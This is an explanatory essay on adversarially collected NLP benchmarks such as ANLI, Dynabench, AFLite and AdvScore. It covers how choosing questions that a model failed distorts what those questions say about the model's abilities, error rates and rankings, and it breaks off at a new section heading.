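A confirmed failure shows that the model was wrong, but not which ability it lacked. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) looks for patterns in 3,200 of the confirmed failures. An expert in linguistics tagged each pair with the kinds of reasoning a person would use to reach the right label. The scheme has 40 types under a few broad headings, and a pair can have several tags. The tagging took several hundred hours.

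| Kind of reasoning | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical (quantities, dates, ages) | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic (word meanings, comparison, negation) | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Negation alone | 5.6% | 9.8% | 15.8% |
| Reference (who or what a phrase refers to) | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky (wordplay, word order, implied meaning) | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
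| Outside facts and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

The share of numerical pairs halved between the first round and the last. Williams and colleagues suggest that workers changed tactics as the models improved. In their explanation, workers often used dates and ages against BERT because these defeated it easily. The next model was trained on those failures, so the same trick worked less often and workers found other ways to cause mistakes. If they are right, the mix of failures in each round is a guide to what that round's model could not do.

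The difficulty is that the mix also depends on what workers choose to write. Suppose for simplicity that each hypothesis tests one main kind of reasoning. The share of failures that belong to kind k is then

s_k = t_k f_k / Σ_j t_j f_j

Here t_k is the share of attempts that use kind k, and f_k is the model's failure rate on those attempts. Williams and colleagues' explanation starts with a fall in f_k for numerical reasoning. But s_k also falls if workers write fewer numerical hypotheses, regardless of the model's ability.

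Crowd workers had less reason to write numerical pairs in round three because fewer of the source texts contained numbers. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and about 72% of the texts in the first two rounds contained numbers, compared with 42% in round three. Between rounds one and two, when all the texts came from Wikipedia, the share of numerical pairs fell by only 2.3 points, which is about one standard error for two samples of 1,000 and could easily be chance. The large drop came only with the new genres. Among fiction pairs, 3.5% were numerical, compared with 39.7% of Wikipedia pairs.

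The 39.7% figure appears to combine the Wikipedia pairs from all three rounds. If it does, workers given Wikipedia texts were still writing numerical pairs about 40% of the time in round three, much the same as in round one, and the change of genre would account for nearly all of the halving.

Training may still have made the model better with numbers. On Wikipedia texts, roughly 7.5% of hypotheses were confirmed numerical failures in round one, compared with 3.1% in round two and 2.8% in round three. But other kinds of failure became rarer at a similar rate, so these figures could reflect a general improvement.

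A set of "stress tests" from 2018, each targeting one kind of difficulty, provides more specific evidence. Nie and colleagues found that adding their adversarial data to RoBERTa's training raised its accuracy on the numerical test from 62.1% to 80.6%, but its accuracy on the negation test stayed at about 62%.

The results for negation are stronger evidence that testers moved on than the results for numbers. Negation's share of the failures rose from 5.6% to 9.8% between rounds one and two, while the source of the texts stayed the same. We would expect such an increase, which is about 3.5 standard errors, if workers turned to a weakness that training had not fixed. But the model also changed from BERT to RoBERTa, and the two may have had different weaknesses from the start. The standard error calculation also treats the pairs as independent, although one worker could write many of them.

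Workers' habits are another possible explanation. "Born", "years" and "died" are among the most common words in the hypotheses, and a worker writing about a biography may use the first date in it whether or not the model is bad at dates. Researchers could check this by tagging a sample of the hypotheses that the model judged correctly, many of which are in the training data. Comparing these with the failures would give an estimate of f_k for each kind of reasoning, separating how often workers tried it from how often the model got it wrong.

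The tags are mostly one person's judgement. A second linguist tagged 200 of the pairs, and the two agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a pair was numerical. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. Kappa was only 0.16 for outside facts and plausibility, so small changes in that category mean little. In a smaller tagging exercise, Nie and colleagues also found that numerical pairs fell from 38% in round one to 10% or 17% in round three (their paper gives both figures).

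For each kind of reasoning, Williams and colleagues report the average probability that a model gave to the correct label, rather than its accuracy. This probability can be low even when the model answers correctly. For example, a model that puts 40% on the correct label and 30% on each of the other two gets the question right.

By this measure, the RoBERTa model from round three averaged between 0.65 and 0.73 on the five broad kinds of reasoning in the round-one pairs. On the round-three pairs, which workers had written to defeat it, it averaged between 0.20 and 0.25. Its average therefore depended far more on the round a pair came from than on the broad kind of reasoning the pair needed.

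Scores differed more between narrower types. Across all the rounds, the same model averaged 0.59 on pairs involving dates but 0.30 on pairs that required counting. In one counting pair, the text names the two founders of an institute and the hypothesis is that two men founded it. The lower counting score could reflect a real gap in the model's abilities, but only about 74 of the 3,200 pairs involve counting.

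### What became of ANLI and Dynabench

Nie and colleagues planned to add a new round whenever models did well on the existing ones. In 2020 Facebook AI, where most of them worked, launched Dynabench, a public website where people could try to fool models on NLI and other language tasks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, later took over the platform. The first three rounds, known as ANLI, became a fixed benchmark, the kind of test the procedure was meant to improve on.

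The original results already showed that it is hard to infer an ability from an ANLI score. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the test questions from rounds one, two and three. A version given only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. Adding the text therefore raised the score by 24 points in round one but by less than three in each later round. RoBERTa's 44.4% in round three is above chance but is little evidence that the model was reasoning about the text. The low score also does not fairly measure what RoBERTa lacked, because workers had selected questions that defeated RoBERTa models.

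GPT-3's developers reported in 2020 that it did little better than chance on ANLI. After that, companies building large language models mostly stopped reporting NLI results. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested six Llama and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Even the largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, did not score above 70% on round three. The researchers also trained two models to check whether ANLI questions in the training data were inflating scores, and found no convincing sign of it.

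Researchers still use ANLI in 2026, mostly with smaller models. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on NLI data, and it scored 70.4%, 57.2% and 55.3% on the three rounds. It did slightly worse than the 2019 RoBERTa in round one but clearly better in the other two.

In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six open models on round three without further training. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights the three labels equally and is usually close to accuracy when the labels are balanced. The models scored between 45.5 and 61.5 without worked examples in the prompt. The best score with examples was 66.84, from Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, after the researchers had tried various numbers and lengths of example.

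These models are far weaker than the best systems of 2026, so their scores do not show how much of round three is still difficult. A score of 100% on that round is not a realistic target, because individual checkers agreed with the writers' labels only about 84% of the time, and Williams and colleagues' expert judged 7.6% of the pairs ambiguous.

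## What a score means when questions were chosen because a model failed them

The selection that made ANLI's later rounds unfair to RoBERTa also distorts the scores of other models, including ones the workers never saw.

Suppose that models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. Both fail the same 100 questions, and each fails another 100 that the other answers correctly. If a tester keeps only the 200 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they did equally well on the full set. B scores higher because the test no longer includes the 100 questions that only B failed. If the tester had kept B's failures instead, the scores would be reversed.

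B's score depends on how much its errors overlap with A's. B would score 0% on A's failures if the two models shared all 200 errors, and 100% if they shared none. The overlap can even make a better model score lower than a worse one, as the example of two more invented models shows.

| Model | Correct, all 1,000 questions | Errors shared with A | Score on A's 200 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 0% |
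| B | 800 | 100 | 50% |
| C | 850 | 120 | 40% |
| D | 700 | 60 | 70% |

D scores lowest of the four on the full set but highest on the questions A failed, because its errors are unrelated to A's. The two models share sixty errors, as many as chance alone would produce.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this overlap. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of questions that both get wrong is

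p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models with the same accuracy a therefore each score a(1 − ρ) on the questions the other failed. In the example, ρ is 0.375, so each scores 0.8 × 0.625, or 50%.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true or false, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. On the false statements, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. With correlations of that size, a model with 80% accuracy would score about 51% on the questions that an equally accurate model of the same family failed, and about 59% if that model came from a different family. Other tasks will give other correlations, but a model can evidently lose several points just because it belongs to the same family as the model used to select the questions.

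Models that fail the same question also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often agreed on the answer, and that agreement was higher among accurate models and among related ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

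Even so, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. The best model failed 9.5% of the questions, but about five-sixths of those were answered correctly by at least one other model. On a test made only of the questions it failed, the best model would score 0% and rank below models that it beats on the full set.

### The case against adversarial test sets

In 2021 two researchers objected to the growing use of such sets. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed with the people behind Dynabench that the standard benchmarks no longer worked, since models with near-perfect scores still failed simple tests of the same skills. They proposed four criteria for a good benchmark:

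- A higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task, which requires questions that cover all the relevant skills and allow no shortcuts.
- The official answers should be correct and unambiguous.
- The test should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters.
- It should reveal harmful social biases and give developers no incentive to build biased systems.

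Adversarial collection helps most with the third criterion, statistical power. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand questions, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many, so hard questions save a great deal of money. Bowman and Dahl argue that selecting failures makes the test harder but undermines the first criterion, validity, because it removes skills that the opposing model has already mastered, even if the task requires them. In the formula for aggregate accuracy, the opposing model's weaknesses determine the weights w_k. If that model handles negation well, few negation questions survive, and a later model could lose that ability with hardly any effect on its score.

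They also point out that developers can gain by making a model different from the opponent without making it better. For example, a developer could avoid all the text the opponent was trained on, so that the new model's mistakes fall on different questions. Model D is an example of how large the gain could be.

Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that if a model makes any errors, someone can assemble a test on which it scores zero, and similar models will do badly on it too. Someone could also build such a test for a careful human, because many official answers in language tests record a majority opinion that a reasonable person may disagree with. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

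Researchers had nevertheless cited them as such measures. In one of Bowman's examples, Talmor and colleagues (2020) relied on the ANLI results to say that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". ANLI does contain many failures involving negation, but a model that usually handled negation correctly could have produced them all, given enough attempts to fool it.

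Bowman calls this kind of error underclaiming. Citing old failures is another form of it. The best system that Jia and Liang tested in 2017 scored 39 on their altered passages. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69, which halved the error rate, yet a prominent 2020 paper still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman worries that companies that can see their systems working will stop listening to researchers who deny it, even when the same researchers warn of real harms. He asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

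The score still has some meaning if the testers also publish how many questions they discarded, because readers can then calculate a lower limit on the model's error rate. In the example, A failed 20% of the candidate questions and B failed half of those, so B must fail at least 10% of all the candidates. B's true error rate is 20%.

### What selection does to rankings

Bowman left open whether adversarial sets can still show which of two models is better. He and his co-authors examined this in Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Paying people to write questions against many different models would have cost too much, so they mostly used AFLite, an algorithm that selects hard questions from an existing set:

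1. Train the opposing model on part of the task's training data, and use it to convert every question into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of the converted training questions.
3. Remove the test questions that most of these classifiers answer correctly.
4. Repeat until a round removes few questions.

Each of 18 models served both as an opponent, whose wrong answers determined which questions were kept, and as a test-taker. The questions came from two natural language inference datasets (SNLI and MNLI) and two commonsense datasets. Filtering with a stronger opponent generally made the remaining questions harder for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the questions left after filtering with the strongest opponent. Guessing would score 33%.

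The rankings changed with the choice of opponent. On the NLI datasets, when the opponent was strong, all the models scored within about ten points of each other, so a few questions could move a model several places in the ranking. The commonsense rankings also varied, but less, and stronger models still tended to score higher.

Some of this instability is probably noise from models that were close to guessing. However, noise should move models up as well as down, and filtering with a model's own pretrained version never improved its rank. Almost all models dropped several places, except the weakest, which were already at the bottom of the ranking. This one-sided pattern is better evidence of a selection effect than the instability itself.

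Phang and colleagues also found that the NLI questions left after filtering with strong opponents were the ones whose five original human labelers had agreed least. Some of these questions may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or mislabeled, so a model could lose points for defensible answers.

There is less evidence on questions that people wrote. When Phang and colleagues trained models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI, most did no better than chance on rounds two and three. RoBERTa, the opponent in those rounds, fell well below chance, while the largest DeBERTa models did better. Stronger models still did relatively well, so the sets put the opponent at a disadvantage without reordering the whole ranking. The researchers could not reach a firm conclusion because they had too few human-written sets, and none used an opponent as strong as their best filters.

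### The case for adversarial collection

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argued for the method and answered several objections. They mainly argued that a model's worst performance is much more interesting than its average. If a system is to do critical work among people, its developers need to know how it fails when someone tries to make it fail, and fixed benchmarks had repeatedly missed such failures. People used Dynabench to write nearly 20,000 examples for sentiment analysis, the classification of text as positive or negative, which many considered a solved problem. Of these examples, 35% were confirmed model errors.

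Kiela and colleagues accept that a set of questions can depend too heavily on the one model used to select them. They propose using several models with different designs at once, and testing new models on every round as well as on good fixed benchmarks, perhaps giving older rounds less weight. They compare keeping the old rounds to software testing, where developers keep old tests when they add new ones. This partly answers Bowman and Dahl's point about mastered skills, because a skill that was hard for the first model stays in the test.

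Choosing questions against a panel of models makes the test fairer to the models on the panel. If the tester keeps every question that A or B failed, the set has 300 questions. Each model failed 200 of them, so both score 33%. An equally good third model also fails 200 of the original questions, but any that neither A nor B failed are missing from the set, so it scores at least 33%, and usually more. Kiela and colleagues concede that they can offer no guarantee for models outside the panel, and call this "a very valid criticism".

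Bowman and Dahl would welcome adversarial competitions, in which people try to defeat several systems and organizers compare how hard each one is to beat. Dynabench also treats the share of attempts that fool a model as a measure of its quality. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the questions a model failed make a good test for other models.

### Training on the failures

Defenders also argue that adversarial questions make good training data. Two controlled comparisons provide evidence on this and help show whether the failures people find reflect general or narrow weaknesses.

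Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups used the same pool of Wikipedia passages. The researchers then made training sets of equal size, including one of questions that had fooled BERT, one of randomly selected attempts to fool it, and one of ordinary questions.

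Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher on three such tests when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions. But on 9 of 12 other datasets, all ordinary tests, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones, by more than 10 points on six of them.

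Because the researchers kept the unsuccessful attempts, they could separate the effect of trying to fool a model from that of selecting the successes. On SQuAD, BERT scored 56.4% after training on ordinary questions, 51.9% after training on attempts chosen at random and 42.6% after training on successes. The scores were in this order on all 12 datasets, so discarding the failed attempts made the training material worse.

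Unlike the ANLI tags, the same records also show how writers' choices and a model's weaknesses together shape a set of failures. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random attempts to fool BERT and 50 of the successful attempts. Workers trying to fool BERT asked fewer "when" questions, and those questions fooled it about half as often as their questions in general.

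Numerical questions, by contrast, made up 7 of 100 ordinary questions, 18 of 100 attempts and 11 of 100 successes. The attempts suggest that numerical questions were more common among the successes than among ordinary questions mainly because workers tried them more often, although samples of 100 are too small to settle it. Without the attempts, the increase from 7 to 11 might look like evidence that BERT was especially weak with numbers.

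In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked whether adversarial training data becomes more useful over many rounds. They had writers produce NLI examples for only ten passages over 20 rounds. The three conditions were writing with no model, with a fixed RoBERTa, and with a RoBERTa retrained after every round. Experts then wrote about 1,000 test questions on the same passages without testing them against a model.

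Ordinary data gave the best results over the first four rounds. By round 20, however, the model trained on data from the retrained condition was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. People were 93.2% accurate. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much, but the adversarial examples were more varied, and fewer could be answered from their wording alone.

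The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, and ordinary data also gave better results early on in Wallace and colleagues' study. Wallace and colleagues also trained on all the verified attempts, including those the model had answered correctly, so they avoided the selection that had hurt BERT. Their gains did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside NLI tests, the models from all three conditions did about as well as the original model. Twenty rounds of adversarial writing covered those passages thoroughly, but there is no sign that they taught the models a more general ability.

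### Existence, frequency and rank

A set of failures can be evidence for three claims: that a failure exists, that it is common, or that one model is better than another.

Choosing questions because a model failed them does no harm when the aim is to show that the model can make a given mistake. A tester may discard 999 correct answers and publish the one mistake, because a single genuine mistake is enough proof. But selection makes it more important to confirm the official answer and repeat the question, because the chosen questions are more likely to be ambiguous, as Phang and colleagues found, or to have been failed through bad luck on a single run.

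A set of failures cannot support the second claim without a record of the attempts, because a model scores zero on its own failures whether they are common or rare. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that adversarial examples may overemphasize rare events.

Testers can correct for this if they keep a random sample of the questions that the model answered correctly. In the example, they could keep A's 200 failures and 100 of its 800 successes, and count each of those successes eight times. B fails 100 of A's failures and should fail about 12 or 13 of the sampled successes, which gives the correct estimate of about 200 errors in 1,000. Reweighting can't correct the score if the testers discarded all of A's successes. Even the corrected figure describes only the candidate questions, and people trying to fool a model write different questions from people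 who want its help.

Ranking models is the riskiest use of such a score, especially when the ranking includes the opponent or a closely related model. Someone could also exploit the effect deliberately. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for rewording questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, to try to make one chosen model fail while the others still succeed. A fairer comparison would put equal effort into making each model fail, as in Bowman and Dahl's competitions, or test every model on all the candidate questions.

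Newer benchmarks still select questions by failure. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a set of expert questions that leading models had failed. Some newer benchmarks select less strictly. For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) revised 23 reasoning tasks until two Gemini models both scored below 70% on each. They selected whole tasks instead of single questions, so the test still contains many questions that the Gemini models can answer.

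But Kazemi and colleagues sometimes revised questions in response to how a Gemini model solved them. For instance, the model solved long true-or-false expressions by treating them as Python code, so they put statements in ordinary language inside the expressions. That change doesn't lower the score of a rival model that never used the Python method. They acknowledge that a fair comparison between the Gemini models and others may not be possible, and expect newer versions of the models to resolve this. But newer versions may still share many of the old ones' errors, as the higher correlations within model families suggest.

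*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, includes a check for selection effects. Its designers kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused to answer. Because refusing is the safe response, this could inflate those families' scores. The designers compared 15 models from the five families with three from outside and found a large difference, which they attributed to the strong safety training of the Claude and GPT models rather than to the filtering. They may be right, but three outside models are too few to separate the two explanations. Repeating the selection with different families, as Phang and colleagues did with their 18 opponents, would show whether the advantage depends on which families were used for selection.

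## Linguists and trivia writers who aim at particular skills

The crowd workers who wrote ANLI could use any trick that fooled the model, and researchers later sorted the failures by kind of reasoning. Specialists can instead choose an ability first and then write questions that need it. In 2022 a team of linguists and computer scientists from the University of Texas at Austin tried this at the first Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection. Each team in the workshop's contest submitted 100 questions about short passages through Dynabench. The model answered by marking part of the passage, and the team whose questions produced the highest confirmed error rate won.

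### Attacks planned by ability

In *longhorns at DADC 2022*, Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) report that they first listed abilities they expected the model to lack. The list covered word meanings, sentence structure, negation, other people's mental states, and reasoning about numbers, time and everyday facts. It also included coreference, or working out who or what a word such as "their" refers to. The team then tried attacks aimed at these abilities on small samples, noting how often each attack fooled the model and how many passages it could be used on.

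The model answered most kinds of question well, and only a few kinds led to wrong answers more than half the time. For the official entry, the team concentrated on numerical and temporal reasoning, common sense, complex coreference, lists, distractors (details that point to a wrong answer) and "garden path" questions, whose apparent meaning changes in the last word or two.

The model got 62% of the official questions wrong, which put the team first. The organisers' experts had not yet checked those questions, and ANLI's checkers had rejected well over a third of apparent failures, so some of the errors counted here may also be invalid. The team also skipped passages that gave them little to work with, so the 62% does not measure the model's error rate on ordinary questions.

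One temporal question concerned the Opry, a country music show. According to the passage, the show moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked, "Which venue hosted the Opry on June 13, 1935?" The date falls between the two moves, so the answer is the Hillsboro Theatre, but the model chose the Dixie Tabernacle.

Kovatchev and colleagues classed this as a failure of temporal reasoning. But the date in the question differs from the date of the second move by a single digit, and they think recognizing "June 13" misled the model. A model that can put dates in order might still make that mistake.

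Asking where the show was held on June 12 and June 14, 1936 would help to distinguish between the explanations. It was still at the Hillsboro Theatre on June 12 and was at the Dixie Tabernacle on June 14. The two dates look equally similar to the one in the passage, so a model that only matches dates would give the same venue both times, while a model that puts them in order would get both right.

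The same doubt applies to many of the team's labels, because the writers often combined tactics. Another passage described wide belts of dust around stars, with radii above 50 astronomical units, and narrow belts with radii of 20 to 30 units and "relatively sharp boundaries". The team asked about a belt at 80 to 90 units with relatively sharp boundaries, and the model called it narrow. The model may have failed to compare 80 with 50, or followed the copied phrase.

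Kovatchev and colleagues conclude from the high error rate that the model is weak at coreference and at numerical and temporal reasoning. To show this, they would have needed control versions of each question, such as one without the distractor. If the model answered that version correctly, it probably did not lack the ability. Labeling a question in advance with the skill it is meant to test helps a tester decide which control to write first, but it does not identify the cause of an error.

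Correct answers were hard to interpret too. The team gave the model a passage about Stephen Austin, a colonizer of Texas, and asked who had won a Golden Globe for Best Actor in 1997. The model answered Stephen Austin. It evidently tended to pick a prominent name of the right type, which gives the correct answer to every "who" question when a passage mentions only one person. The model may therefore have lacked some of the abilities it seemed to have in the pilot.

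### Showing writers which words drive a guess

The linguists had to work out the model's habits by experiment. In the earlier *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) showed a model's habits to the quizbowl players they had recruited as writers. Quizbowl is an American academic quiz in which a moderator reads a paragraph of clues, from hardest to easiest, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer.

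Clues that are hard for people can be trivial for a machine. Few players know every aria in every opera, but a simple program can identify *Madama Butterfly* from the words "Un Bel Di". The interface helped writers find such giveaways. As they typed, it displayed the model's top five guesses and marked the point where the right answer first ranked top. It also highlighted the words that mattered most to the guess. For the neural model, it estimated how far confidence would fall without each word.

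In one example, a writer chooses Brahms as the answer and begins the question with a clue about Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms the pieces behind his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The model answers correctly almost at once. The writer notices that Brahms's Wikipedia article names Pohl, so he or she replaces the name with Pohl's job as an archivist in Vienna and adds some details about the theme. The model now guesses Chopin. It returns to Brahms when the next sentence mentions the *Variations*, but gets the answer wrong again once the writer gives the title in German.

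The project recorded these edits, so each question has a history of versions that the model answered correctly or incorrectly. Comparing these versions is closer to a controlled comparison than looking at a single failed question, although writers often changed several things at once. The Brahms edits suggest that the model depended on exact names. This is a weakness in recognizing familiar facts in new words, and it need not involve deeper reasoning.

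In all, 115 people wrote 1,213 questions. Wallace and colleagues read the edit histories of 100 of these questions and sorted the tactics as follows, counting some questions more than once.

| Tactic | Share of sample | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a familiar clue | 38% | Describing suicide as a "self-inflicted method of death" |
| Adding an unfamiliar clue | 26% | A critic's remark about the price of eggs in a play |
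| Requiring several steps | 25% | Identifying Lincoln from a speech given at his memorial |
| Combining known clues | 15% | Identifying Tecumseh from his brother and the battle where he died |
| Suggesting the wrong type of answer | 7% | Introducing Bill Clinton by his appearance in a film |
| Logic or calculation | 5% | Adding 150 to the number of Spartans at Thermopylae |

Like the ANLI tags, these shares do not show which tactics worked best. Writers could also give up and submit a question that the model had answered correctly. Rewording and unfamiliar clues were the most common tactics, and an unfamiliar clue may show only that the model was not trained on a fact.

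The adversarial questions were not unusually hard for people. Players answered 89.7% of a sample of 60 correctly, compared with 84.2% of 60 ordinary championship questions, a difference that could be chance. They also answered the adversarial questions earlier. Models did much worse on the adversarial questions than on ordinary ones. The accuracy of a neural model that the writers had never seen fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on questions written against a search-based system. In a live match on adversarial questions, a team of national-level players beat the best quizbowl system of the time 300–30, although the system had beaten a comparable team 475–200 on ordinary questions.

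However, some of the weaknesses were specific to one type of model. Questions written against the search-based system also fooled the neural models, but questions written against a neural model had little effect on the search-based system. Without the second comparison, a reader could easily have mistaken a weakness of neural models for a general limit on machine reasoning.

### Writing against language models

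By 2023 language models had far more knowledge and gave fewer visible clues to how they reached an answer. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) describes a new interface and contest. The interface showed answers from two small language models and the Wikipedia sentences that a search system had found for the question. ChatGPT was too slow to include, but writers learnt afterwards whether their questions had fooled it.

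Some writers resorted to vague questions against the stronger opponents. One asked for a 1987 song with a line that rhymes with "ketchup", which describes many songs. The model gets such a question wrong, but people can't answer it either. When Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber estimated difficulty separately for people and machines, they found that 39% of the questions were hard only for machines, 36% were hard for both, and 13% were hard only for people. A contest that counted only the machines' errors would have rewarded the first two groups equally.

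Other failures came from missing information. When asked about the actor who slapped someone at an awards show in defence of his wife, ChatGPT named Brad Pitt. Given a Wikipedia passage about the event, it correctly answered Will Smith. The question was adversarial because it fooled the model, but the follow-up suggests that the model lacked a recent fact and could reason from that fact once it was supplied.

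### Hard for models or hard for everyone

To reward questions that defeat models but not people, the same research group turned to item response theory, which designers of school and university tests use to estimate the skill of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, start from its standard formula:

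p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_j(β_i − θ_j)))

Here p_ij is the chance that answerer i, who may be a person or a model, gets question j right, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The answerer's skill, β_i, and the question's difficulty, θ_j, are on the same scale. When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The question's discriminability, γ_j, sets how steeply the chance rises as skill increases. A computer finds the values of β_i, θ_j and γ_j that best fit the record of who answered which questions correctly.

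Suppose that skilled people have a skill of 0.5 and skilled models a skill of 0. On a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discriminability of 2, the exponent for people is −2 × (0.5 − 0) = −1. Their chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, while the models' chance is 50%. Changing the difficulty or the discriminability can almost remove this gap.

| Invented question | Difficulty θ | Discriminability γ | People | Models | Gap |
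|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and moderately hard | 0 | 2 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 0.231 |
| Too hard for everyone | 3 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Ambiguous | 0 | 0.1 | 51.2% | 50.0% | 0.012 |

AdvScore builds on this gap:

AdvScore_j = μ_j / (1 + δ_j) × (1 + κ_j)

- The margin μ_j is the gap itself, or the chance for skilled people minus the chance for skilled models. "Skilled" means above the average of their own group.
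- The disagreement δ_j is the average distance between the most skilled people's chances and the mean of those chances. Sung and colleagues intend it as a penalty for ambiguity.
- The bonus κ_j rewards questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. Sung and colleagues define it through the total statistical information a question provides, which in this formula works out at exactly γ_j, so κ_j = 1 − e^(−γ_j).

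The clear question in the table has a κ of 0.865, so if δ is 0.1, its score is 0.231 / 1.1 × 1.865, or 0.39. One real question is which compass direction appears in no US state's name. In the published illustration, three people answer "East", while three models answer "South", "West" and "East". Sung and colleagues give the question a margin of 0.142, a disagreement of 0.097 and a bonus of 0.760. These values produce a score of 0.23, although the paper prints 0.250.

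The score works well for questions that are too hard for everyone, because their margin is close to zero. The penalty for ambiguity, δ, is less convincing. An ambiguous question has low discriminability, so the formula gives all the experts about the same chance of answering correctly, and δ is nearly zero. The penalty is larger on a clear question that rewards skill, because experts of different skill have different chances. The published averages fit this pattern, with δ at 0.01 for the dataset with the lowest κ and at 0.08 and 0.11 for the two with the highest. The small margin keeps an ambiguous question's score low, and the penalty adds little.

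A more serious limitation is that the formula assigns each answerer a single skill, whatever the question is about. If skilled people have a higher β than skilled models, the formula gives people the better chance on every question. It cannot represent a set in which people are better at common sense and models are better at dates. Sung and colleagues report that every question in their new dataset has a positive score, but the formula guarantees this if people have the higher skill overall.

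The reverse happens in Bamboogle, a set of general knowledge questions on which models did better overall. One question asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. People got it right 45% of the time and models only 17%, yet its AdvScore is −0.365. Sung and colleagues take such cases as evidence that raw success rates can mislead. They can, but someone looking for a specific missing ability would want to find questions like this, on which the generally weaker group does better. The separate difficulties in the earlier analysis could have identified this one.

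### AdvQA and the older sets

The new dataset, AdvQA, has 182 questions from the 2023 contest. Sung and colleagues used ten models released between 2020 and 2024 to compare it with the *Trick Me If You Can* questions, Bamboogle, and FM2, a collection of true and false claims from a fact-checking game. They report 9,347 human responses in the abstract, but 10,391 for Bamboogle alone and another 1,839 for AdvQA in the main text.

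| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin μ | Disagreement δ | Bonus κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Trick Me If You Can | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

AdvQA had the highest score, and its score fell least as newer models joined the comparison. The *Trick Me If You Can* questions had the highest score in 2020 but then dropped sharply, and models have done better than humans on FM2 and Bamboogle since 2022. AdvQA's lead may come partly from the people who answered it, who included eight teams of trivia experts, whereas Bamboogle's human answers came from crowd workers. AdvQA was also newer, so models had less opportunity to train on it or on similar questions.

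Sung and colleagues tagged each question by tactic and topic, then fitted a statistical model to the scores to find out which kinds favoured people most. Common sense and the topic "lifestyle" did, but only 8 questions had the common-sense tag and 11 the lifestyle tag, so a few unusual questions could have produced the result.

The tags are debatable as well. In the example for common sense, the solver must name the play you get if you take away four from a group including Barnard and Smith. Those are two of the Seven Sisters, a group of American women's colleges, and seven minus four gives Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. A solver needs to know about colleges and plays, subtract, and guess that the question is a pun, so a model's failure doesn't seem to count against its common sense in particular.

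### Contests since 2019

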